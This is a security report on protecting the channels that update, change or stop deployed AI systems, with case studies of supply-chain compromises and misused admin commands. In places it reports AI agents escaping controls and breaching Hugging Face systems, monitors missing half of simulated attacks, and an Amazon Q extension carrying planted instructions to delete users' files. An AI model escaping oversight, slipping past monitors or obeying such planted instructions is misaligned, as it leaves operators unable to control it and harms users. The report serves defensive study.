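# Securing the channels that update, change or shut down deployed AI systems

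## What channels carry updates and stop commands to deployed AI?

A deployed AI system is a trained model in everyday use, together with the software around it. Examples include a chatbot that answers from a data centre, a document reader on a bank's own computers and the driving system of a robotaxi. Most of these systems keep changing after release, as their operators replace the model, patch the software around it, adjust its instructions and sometimes switch it off. Operators usually do this over a network, often on thousands of machines at once. A fleet is all the running copies that one party can update or stop. The update channel is the whole path that a change or command takes from the person who authorises it to the running system. Developers depend on this channel to fix dangerous faults they discover after release, but an intruder who takes it over can change or stop the same systems.

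### What travels through the channel

Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Replacing them effectively replaces the model, even if the product keeps its name. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the operational logic of an AI system and warns that altered weights can degrade the system or open it to targeted attacks. An engineer comparing two versions sees billions of slightly different numbers, so a harmful change doesn't stand out the way a strange line of code might.

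New software is the more familiar cargo: the program that runs the model, the tools it can call, the operating system underneath.

Settings are smaller and faster to change. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and limits on each customer's usage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty controls that apply while a model is running, drawing mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harmful content, but doesn't let them change its filter for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic caps its lowest usage tier at 50 requests a minute and a much higher tier at 4,000. Lowering a customer's cap slows that customer down without new software, so a setting can serve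 as a partial stop.

A stop command is an order that halts, suspends or cuts off access to a running AI system. Legislators and journalists usually say "kill switch", as in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require certain companies to maintain a shutdown capability.

### The path of a single change

*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes how small connected devices should receive new firmware, their built-in software. The same architecture can deliver configuration data and keys, and it needs little adaptation to deliver new model weights, for example to a fleet of delivery robots.

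After someone authorises the change, engineers train or adjust the model, convert it to the format the robots run, and package it. A manifest accompanies the package. The IETF's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* defines a manifest as a concise, machine-readable document that describes the update and helps protect it.

Signing depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and altering a single bit of a hundred-gigabyte weight file changes about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. But a hash alone protects very little, because an intruder who can swap the file on a server can often swap the hash posted beside it.

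A digital signature closes that gap. The signer generates two linked keys, a signing key *sk* that stays secret and a verification key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). Anyone with *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which should return true only if someone used *sk* to sign exactly that hash. The robots leave the factory with *pk* installed and need no secret of their own to check a signature.

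The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2018) gives two purposes for signing code: data integrity (the file has not changed) and source authentication (it came from the key's holder). A companion bulletin separates the roles of developer, signer and verifier, so the engineer who writes a change need not be the person who can sign it. A harmful file can still have a valid signature, as can a file signed by someone who wasn't authorized to use the key.

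The company then stores the signed package on a server. For model weights, RAND recommends encryption in storage and in transit, role-based access, and version monitoring. Moran adds that whoever writes an update should not have permission to upload it to the server and launch it. They should instead offer it to the operator of the devices, who decides whether to deploy it.

A robot may check the server for updates at intervals, or the server may notify the robot when there is one. Because the files might travel through another company's delivery network, by broadcast or on a USB stick, Moran applies the protection to the manifest and the file, so that it holds whichever route they take.

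Before downloading anything, the robot's software checks that the signer of the manifest has the authority to update this machine. It then must check that the file is intact, suits this model of robot, and is no older than the version already running. A signature on the file shows only that the file is intact. The robot also needs its own list of trusted signers to check authority, and device identifiers and a sequence number in the manifest to check the model and version.

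Activation usually means halting the old version and handing control to a small, more trusted program, which verifies the new version again and starts it. A power cut during this process must not leave the device unusable. If the new version is invalid, the only remedies Moran sees are to keep another valid version on the device or to be able to fetch one. Returning a fleet to an earlier version is called a rollback. In a staged rollout, careful operators activate a change on a small part of the fleet first and extend it further only if nothing goes wrong.

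The last step is confirmation. A component that Moran calls the status tracker records which devices have the update and which are still waiting for it. Without this record, the operator knows what it sent but not what the devices are running.

A stop command skips most of this because there is no model to build and hardly anything to store. The main difficulty is the first step, deciding to send it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A monitoring model now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who are to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Based on its own reconstruction in hindsight, OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its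 security team more than a day before the breach. But monitoring can also miss an incident, and then staff don't know to send a stop command. In Anthropic's published tests of its own monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

### Who holds the machine

How much of this path a developer controls depends on where the model runs.

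| Deployment | Who holds the machine | Who can change or stop it from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer, or a data centre it rents from | The developer, for every user at once |
| On a customer's or cloud provider's systems | The customer or cloud provider | The holder; the developer only with the holder's cooperation |
| In a vehicle or robot | The owner or fleet operator | The manufacturer or operator, while a connection lasts |
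| Downloaded open weights | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, for the copies as a whole |

Developers have the most control over models they host themselves. They can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down entirely, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes how simple a local cutoff can be: "You literally unplug a cable." Axios objects that powerful systems run across many computers and have no single plug. The two claims are compatible because Vermeer is describing a local cutoff. The software that manages the servers can reach all of them, so it is worth protecting.

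Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon's own staff own and operate, and the developers have no access to those accounts. This keeps customers' prompts private, but it also means that a developer would have to get Amazon to halt its model there. A developer may have even less control over a model on a customer's own premises, since the customer may postpone updates or keep the machine off the internet.

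Ansari rated each of his twenty controls against adversaries in different positions. He judged thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, but the result for state-level deployers is hard to dispute, because whoever runs the machine can disconnect it or send back false reports about what it is doing.

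A vehicle or robot is also in someone else's possession, and because it moves, it loses its connection in places such as tunnels and basements. It often contains several processors that need matching software, and Moran notes that it is difficult to upgrade them together as one all-or-nothing change. Stopping it can also be physically dangerous, for example when a car halts on a level crossing. Designers therefore choose a safe state for the system to enter when it is stopped or loses contact, so that it does the least harm.

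When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it has no channel to a copy once someone has downloaded it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its own open models, acknowledges that after release the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same conclusion for all open-weight models. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misuse, but copies remain on other sites and private disks. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to remove the model's own refusals, although Ansari notes that controls outside the model, such as a hosting platform's access rules, may still work after retraining.

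### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, starts by comparing AI shutdowns to the emergency shutdown systems that industrial plants have had for decades. The explainer, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, sorts the possible ways to stop an AI system into levels, from the hardware and buildings it needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties (not necessarily the developer) with the technical control to carry out a shutdown.

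Stops at any level can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network intervention can block one address or many. Broader measures do more collateral damage. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a fairly narrow example called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs for its task. The underlying model can keep serving everyone else, and its developer does not need to be involved.

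The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest filtering network addresses, restricting access, blocking the harness (the software through which a model uses tools) or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, under several owners. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, how to reach them, and how to tell whether it worked. Finding the owner's telephone number may well take the most time.

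Ansari's entry for an off-switch includes four procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version on a timetable, and terminating the platform in a catastrophe. Providers' public documents cover only some of these. Anthropic describes how its Safeguards Team escalates from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and then ending it. OpenAI commits to giving advance notice, by email and on a public page, before it retires a model. Amazon follows its standard process for withdrawing services, which includes notice and help with moving elsewhere. Google does much the same and also has terms for revoking access to designated powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

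Ansari cites no provider document for the fourth procedure. The companies' documents mostly cover customer discipline and orderly retirement, and a retirement process that gives months of warning does little to prepare a company for an emergency. Ansari rates the off-switch "currently deployable", by which he means that commercial technology for it exists. He does not establish that it would withstand a determined adversary. His copies of the documents date from May 2026, so they may not include newer arrangements such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

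### How the channel fails

An intruder can alter an update before or after the company signs it. If the intruder alters the file after it is signed, the signature no longer matches and a properly built device rejects it. But if the intruder alters it earlier, while engineers are building the package, the company signs the altered file and every device in the fleet accepts it.

Commands can be forged or misused. In a forgery, someone without authority gets a system to accept a command, perhaps because the system checks too little. Misuse occurs when a disgruntled employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's login, sends a real command using a real account or key. Signature checks can't detect misuse because the running system receives exactly what it would receive on an ordinary day.

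An authorised engineer can accidentally send a faulty setting, or send the right setting to the wrong machines. Verification does not catch these mistakes because the message is genuine, but testing, staged rollout and confirmation might.

In a replay attack, someone resends an old update or command that was validly signed. An old update can bring back a weakness that the developer has since fixed, and an old order to resume could undo a stop. Because the signature is still valid, the receiver also needs evidence that the message is new, such as the sequence number in Moran's manifest.

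Finally, a genuine command may never arrive, because the machine is offline, has moved, or belongs to someone who blocks the message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) starts from the premise that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips in unknown, shielded places with no internet connection. It proposes chips that work only if they have recently received authorisation. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar scheme to Hall, with a message due every minute. This kind of time-limited permission is a lease, and the system stops when nobody renews it. A lease can therefore stop machines that a command cannot reach, but it also means that anyone who can block the renewals, or any fault that interrupts them, can stop the fleet.

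## How have attackers put malicious changes into trusted updates?

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder breaks into a company or project that supplies software and uses that access to reach everyone who installs it. Most of the well-documented cases involve ordinary programs, such as an accounting package or a text editor, but since late 2024 attackers have also altered several widely used AI tools. The cases differ mainly in which stage of the update channel the intruder reached, which largely determines whether a signature check could have helped.

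### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a program that researchers named NotPetya spread through companies in Ukraine and then abroad, scrambling their disks. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. Anton Cherepanov of the security firm ESET traced the outbreak to M.E.Doc, tax-filing software used by Ukrainian businesses. He found a backdoor (a hidden means of remote access) in three M.E.Doc updates, the earliest from 14 April. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code.

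The backdoor fetched commands from M.E.Doc's update server, so its traffic looked like a routine check for a new version. It also collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could tell exactly whose network they were in. They could have spied quietly on a few chosen targets, but they instead sent out a program that destroyed data indiscriminately.

Cisco's Talos security team examined the update server and found that the attackers had logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials. The backdoor went unnoticed for about ten weeks, until machines began to fail. M.E.Doc had about 400,000 customers, according to press reports at the time, but the number who installed an altered version is not public. The damage spread far beyond them because NotPetya copied itself between machines on a network. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers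 and 45,000 PCs, and the White House estimated total damage at $10 billion.

### Notepad++: a swap during delivery

From June 2025, attackers sent malicious updates to some users of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, without changing the program's code. According to the developer's statements, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), the attackers broke into a server at the company that hosted the Notepad++ website. They then redirected certain users' update requests to a server they controlled.

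A signature check should have caught this. Recent Notepad++ installers carried a signature from a recognised certificate authority, but the updater did not verify the signature and certificate of its downloads until version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025. The developer has since also begun signing the update server's replies, so that an attacker can't redirect the updater with a forged one.

The host, Hostinger, says the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when scheduled maintenance updated its core software. But they kept a stolen login for an internal service until 2 December, which could have let them keep redirecting users for another three months. According to an outside expert's analysis, the attack ended on 10 November. Replacing the logins in September would have cut off this remaining access, but Hostinger did not spot the suspicious activity until 1 December.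 By 2 December, the researcher Kevin Beaumont had already heard from three organisations with security incidents, all with interests in East Asia, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by a reader of Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in Notepad++* (2026).

The attackers chose their victims carefully. Kaspersky, a security company, saw attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines and a financial organisation in El Salvador. It can only count machines it has data on, so the true total may be higher. The attackers replaced their malware and servers about once a month, and Kaspersky (2026) warns that organisations which searched only for the traces published from October may have missed earlier infections. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) links the backdoor to a hacking group known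 as Lotus Blossom.

### SolarWinds and 3CX: changes made during the build

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a set of programs for monitoring computer networks. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates a break-in at the company to as early as January 2019. The U.S. government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, attackers tested in October 2019 whether they could insert code into Orion while the company's machines were building it. Months later they inserted a backdoor into versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. A program they had planted in the automated build environment added the backdoor during each build. They never modified the stored source code, so an engineer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

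SolarWinds signed and sent out an Orion update containing a component that attackers had altered. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) identifies the component as a digitally signed Orion plug-in. Once installed, the plug-in stayed dormant for about two weeks, then sent information about the customer's systems to the attackers, who decided whether to go further.

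Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on a server without internet access. For the rest, the company relied on a sample of network records, which showed that very few of their servers had communicated with the attackers. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, though it says that estimates from the government and other researchers are consistent with its own. The victims included nine federal agencies. GAO notes that although the attackers mainly wanted to spy, the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The attackers could therefore have caused damage like NotPetya's.

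The security firm FireEye uncovered the campaign after detecting intruders in its own systems in November 2020, as GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* recounts. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Customers could already download the altered software about eight months before FireEye detected the intruders.

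SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to make the same change in all three.

The breach of 3CX, which sells internet telephone software to more than 600,000 customers, began with another company's signed program. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_Trader, a program for financial traders, on a personal computer. Its maker, Trading Technologies, had retired X_Trader in 2020, but North Korean attackers had added a backdoor to a copy on the company's website. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* notes that the installer carried a valid Trading Technologies signature. The attackers stole the employee's work login and entered 3CX's network two days after infecting the computer. From there they reached the machines that build 3CX's Windows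 and Mac programs.

Those servers also signed the finished programs, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. So the altered 3CX app, like X_Trader before it, shipped with a digital signature, as NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023) confirms.

This time the attack was discovered quickly. Customers began downloading the altered app in March 2023, and by 22 March antivirus companies were detecting malicious activity. The Irish alert links to a thread about these antivirus warnings on 3CX's customer forum. But 3CX's *Security Incident Update* dates the reports that prompted its investigation to 29 March, so up to a week passed between the first detections and the company's response.

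Mandiant, which investigated the breach, does not know how many customers downloaded the altered app. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) says only that the attack affected a subset of systems. The attackers again singled out a few victims. Kaspersky's *Cryptocurrency companies targeted via Gopuram malware through the 3CX attack* (2023) reports that they installed a second backdoor on fewer than ten machines.

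Trading Technologies disputes that it was part of a supply-chain attack, because it had never supplied 3CX and had told its clients that X_Trader was discontinued. It says 97 people downloaded the altered version. But in November 2021 someone signed the discontinued product with the company's certificate, and nobody at the company noticed. By April 2023 the certificate had expired, and the company still had not revoked it. AI developers also retire products, and an old model that stays available for download with a valid signature would give attackers a similar opportunity.

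### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer

Volunteers maintain XZ Utils, a small compression tool found in nearly every version of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful work for more than two years and gained the authority to publish releases. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released two weeks later, contained a backdoor aimed at the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release files but not in the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

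The attacker, Jia Tan, was an authorised maintainer and signed the release files. The signatures were valid and correctly showed that a maintainer had approved the files.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He found the cause and reported it on a public security mailing list on 29 March, five weeks after the first altered release. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test and frequently updated editions of Linux, because the more stable editions adopt new software later. No break-in through the backdoor is publicly known. The delay worked much like a staged rollout, but it would have achieved little if Freund had not investigated the slow logins.

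### AI software

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a company's programs use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others through a single interface. Companies often give it login keys for several of these providers, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They contained code to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

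*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the company ran during its builds. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system, which had not pinned the scanner to a known version, ran a compromised copy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read passwords it did not need.

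The attackers appear to have used those passwords to upload their packages directly to PyPI, skipping the official build, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They did not alter the main source code. The next day, Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) alerted the mailing list Freund had used two years earlier.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI, which quarantined the packages after they had been available for about 40 minutes. Meanwhile, someone using the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub, which hosts the code, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam. This would have made it harder for users to find advice there. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled the owner's account.

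LiteLLM has not said how many people installed the malicious versions. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* cites 95 million downloads in the preceding month. At that average rate, users would download about 88,000 copies in 40 minutes, but many automated systems install a specific older version, so there could be far fewer victims. Customers running LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run package of the software) were not affected, because that image specifies the exact version of each component. LiteLLM has since begun signing its images and moving to short-lived publishing credentials.

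In July 2025 an intruder altered the extension that runs Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, in a popular code editor. The intruder added instructions in English for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS traced the breach to an overly permissive access token in its build system. Amazon included the change in an official release, which stayed available for about a week until outside researchers reported the problem. The extension had almost a million installations, and no safeguard stopped the malicious code, but AWS says a syntax error prevented it from running. Malware scanners may also miss instructions in plain English, which an AI agent with access to a user's files can carry out.

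Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, suffered a similar attack in December 2024. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Users noticed that the published package did not match the project's source code and reported this on GitHub. Developers of other AI programs that depended on Ultralytics found the miners running in their applications.

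Few companies know everything their AI systems depend on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build and run AI. Those projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 other packages. An attacker who compromises any of these packages could reach the companies that use it, as happened with Trivy.

### Which stage fails most often

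| Case | Where attackers intervened | Signature on the bad update | Received it; known to be exploited | Time unnoticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Program code before release, and the update server | Not reported | Number unknown; very widespread damage | About 10 weeks | Victims, when machines failed |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build | Valid | Up to 18,000; fewer than 100 | About 8 months | FireEye, itself a victim |
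| 3CX, 2023 | Build | Valid | Number unknown; second backdoor on fewer than 10 machines | About 3 weeks or less | Antivirus companies |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Release, by an authorised maintainer | Valid | Mainly users of test editions of Linux; none | 5 weeks | Andres Freund |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Delivery | Not properly checked | Number unknown; about 12 machines | 5 to 6 months | Outside researchers, then the host |
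| Amazon Q, 2025 | Source code, through build credentials | Not reported; official release | Number unknown; none | About a week | Outside researchers |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Publishing, with credentials stolen from the build system | Not reported | Numbers unknown | Under an hour | FutureSearch |

In seven well-known cases, attackers most often got in through the build system. They altered the build itself at SolarWinds and 3CX, and used credentials from the build system in the Amazon Q and LiteLLM cases. Only the Notepad++ attackers relied entirely on interfering with delivery. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they may overstate the build system's share of attacks, because crude attempts to swap an update during delivery often go unreported when a signature check blocks them.

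Still, attackers have a good reason to prefer the build, since a signature check can detect only changes made after signing.

The SolarWinds attackers did not need to steal the signing key, or to forge a signature as the makers of the Flame spyware had done years earlier. Locking the key in a tamper-proof device would not have stopped them, because the company's release process would have used the device to sign the altered file. Comparing independent builds, or comparing the finished program with its source, could have exposed the change. LiteLLM later used the second method to confirm that its earlier releases were clean.

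Testing updates on a few machines first might not have helped much. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, and the malware in the 3CX app was dormant for a random period of one to four weeks, according to MITRE. An operator that watched either new version for three days before sending it to the whole fleet would probably have seen nothing unusual. The Notepad++ attackers redirected only selected users, so a test machine would have received a genuine update unless it was a target.

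In all seven attacks, someone outside the company or project appears to have found the malicious change before the supplier did. People mostly discovered the attacks through side effects, such as wrecked disks, an antivirus warning or a slow login.

### Has anyone replaced a production model's weights?

No attacker is publicly confirmed to have replaced the weights of a model in production. The closest cases involve files on Hugging Face. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models there contained malicious code that attacked any computer that loaded them. The code did not change how an established model answered questions, and the incident did not involve an update to a model that a company was already running.

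The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful replacement could be very hard to detect. Altered weights wouldn't necessarily contact an attacker's server or slow down a login, and the model could behave normally except on a narrow set of questions.

The best remedy from the software cases also works less well for weights. SolarWinds can build the same program three times and compare the results. Training the same model three times generally produces three different sets of weights, even if nobody has interfered. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching hash therefore can't show that a model came from the training process its developer describes. Developers need some other record of where the weights came from (their provenance). They can still check some later steps by repeating them, because converting a trained model to another format usually gives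 identical output from identical input. This would catch a change made during conversion, but not one made during training.

Customers who use a model over the internet can check even less, since they never see the weights. Researchers who tested GPT-4 in 2023 found that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51% in three months. Nothing suggests that an attacker was involved, but OpenAI had published no detailed list of changes that could explain the drop. If an attacker had replaced the weights, these tests might have shown that the model's behaviour had changed, but not why it had changed or who had authorised the change.

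## How have genuine remote commands been misused?

An intruder or employee who can log in as an administrator does not need to tamper with an update, because the systems already accept the administrator's commands. The two most destructive public cases involved office devices and satellite modems, and a smaller one involved xAI's chatbot, Grok.

### Stryker: a wipe order for the whole company

Stryker, a Michigan company that makes surgical and hospital equipment, managed its employees' computers and phones with a Microsoft service called Intune. Administrators can use Intune's single web console to install programs, change settings or erase a device anywhere in the world. Microsoft says erasing, or "wiping", can protect data on lost or stolen devices and prepare machines for new users.

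On 11 March 2026, attackers used this function against Stryker itself. A source told the news site BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel republished, that the attackers had taken over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. Between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, while most of the company's American staff were asleep, they wiped nearly 80,000 devices. Stryker (2026) confirmed the method five days later in a letter from its chief executive, which lists laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers among the losses.

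The number of devices is uncertain. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, put it at more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and said it had shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that day. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* later reported the 200,000 figure as fact. But Stryker's website listed 56,000 employees in 61 countries, so Handala's claims would mean more than three devices per employee and offices in more countries than the company listed. The lower figure is more plausible, though it comes from one unnamed source. The Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry ran the website on which Handala claimed the attack.

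On 23 March, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected the company's initial statement that the attackers had used no malware. Investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, and Stryker still attributes the wiping to Intune. The order to erase an employee's laptop came from the company's own management service, so antivirus software on the laptop would have had little to detect.

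The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The company sent more than 5,000 workers home in Ireland, according to news reports that Krebs on Security cites. Late deliveries of personalised implants forced hospitals to reschedule some operations. By 9 April the factories were fully operational and the ordering systems were working again, according to Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing with the U.S. financial regulator. The company also told investors that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

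Some of the harm came from customers protecting themselves. Paramedics use Stryker's LIFENET service to send heart readings to a hospital before the patient arrives. Stryker said that LIFENET kept working normally, but some hospitals in Maryland disconnected from it as a precaution, and clinicians there had to describe the readings by radio. Prosecutors later wrote that the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care. Healthcare Innovation's *Rapid Response* reports that Boston Children's Hospital blocked Stryker's emails and website, and shut down the associated servers and connections, within about 30 minutes of raising the alarm. These decisions were reasonable because hospitals could not check in the first hours which of Stryker's systems the attackers controlled. If an AI developer were attacked, its customers would probably disconnect too, and lose the service even if its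 models were untouched.

A week after the attack, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), advised organisations that use Intune or similar software to limit each administrator's permissions to the actions and devices that the job requires. It also recommended login methods that resist phishing, and a second administrator's approval for wipes and other high-impact changes. Microsoft had introduced this approval option for wipes in May 2025.

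Stronger logins would have helped Stryker only if the attackers stole the first account by phishing or something similar, and Stryker's public updates don't explain how they got that account. Narrower roles would not have restrained a Global Administrator, who can change the roles. The more important weakness was probably that one compromised account could create a Global Administrator.

### KA-SAT: maintenance commands that disabled modems

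KA-SAT is a satellite that provides internet access in Europe. The American company Viasat bought the broadband business in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous operator's parent company, still ran its ground network. Attackers struck on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that shortly after 3:00 a.m. UTC, several modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. While staff from the two companies worked to force those modems offline, others took their place. The number of modems online was also slowly falling. Then, starting at about 4:15, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. The network lost tens of thousands of modems, including most of those active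 in Ukraine.

The flood was easy to see, but a second attack caused the lasting damage. The intruders entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff reach an internal network from outside. They moved through the network's trusted management section to the part from which Skylogic's staff operated the modems. From there they sent what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once, overwriting essential data in their memory. Aerospace America compared Viasat's account with a study from Johns Hopkins University and a Spanish researcher's examination of an attacked modem, and found that all three agreed on the route through the VPN.

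Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the modems' software images or used the normal update process. The modems could have refused every unsigned update and still have failed, because the attackers used other remote commands. DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, a summary of Viasat's later conference talk, describes malware on the modems. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used those genuine commands to load the malware.

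Within 36 hours, Viasat's engineers had examined several dead modems and discovered the overwritten memory. The hardware was not permanently damaged, and a factory reset could fully restore a modem. But Viasat could not send a repair over the network to a modem that was unable to join it. The company repaired some modems remotely and replaced others, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones. Because Viasat usually dealt with users through distributors, the distributors had to identify the affected customers and help them reconnect. Meanwhile, attackers kept trying to disrupt the network for many weeks.

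### Grok: prompt changes that skipped review

Grok answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Its system prompt affects all of those answers at once.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it after users pointed it out.

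A similar incident followed three months later, on 14 May, when Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, counted dozens of such replies. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes and altered the prompt at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. By the next day Grok appeared to be working normally.

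xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes. It also promised additional checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The additional checks matter most because xAI already had a review process in May, and at least one person was able to change the live prompt without going through it. Such a process depends on everyone choosing to follow it unless the system that serves Grok rejects any prompt without a recorded approval. Publishing the prompts is also useful, since users noticed both changes before xAI announced them. But the GitHub file shows only what xAI says it is running, and someone who can bypass review could presumably change the live prompt without updating the public copy.

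Outsiders can't confirm much of this account. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose who the person was or how they had changed Grok. When asked, Grok told users it had been instructed to treat the genocide story as real, but chatbots often invent such explanations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI did not clarify whether the same change caused comments in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. A company has an obvious interest in blaming an embarrassing answer on one unnamed employee. A tamper-proof log of who changed the prompt and who approved it would let an outside auditor check such a claim.

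### Limiting how much one command can reach

Stryker, Skylogic and xAI could each change a whole fleet from a central point. Central control is hard to avoid, because a company that has to visit every machine cannot repair a dangerous fault quickly. But companies can limit the damage that any one login can do from the console.

One way to limit the damage from a misused command is to divide the fleet. Intune lets a company attach labels called scope tags to its devices, so that an administrator in Ireland, for example, can manage only Irish laptops. Microsoft recommends them to contain the damage from a compromised account. KA-SAT's operators had also divided their network, and the attack stayed within one section that served mainly households. Viasat's government and aviation customers, who used the same satellite, kept their service.

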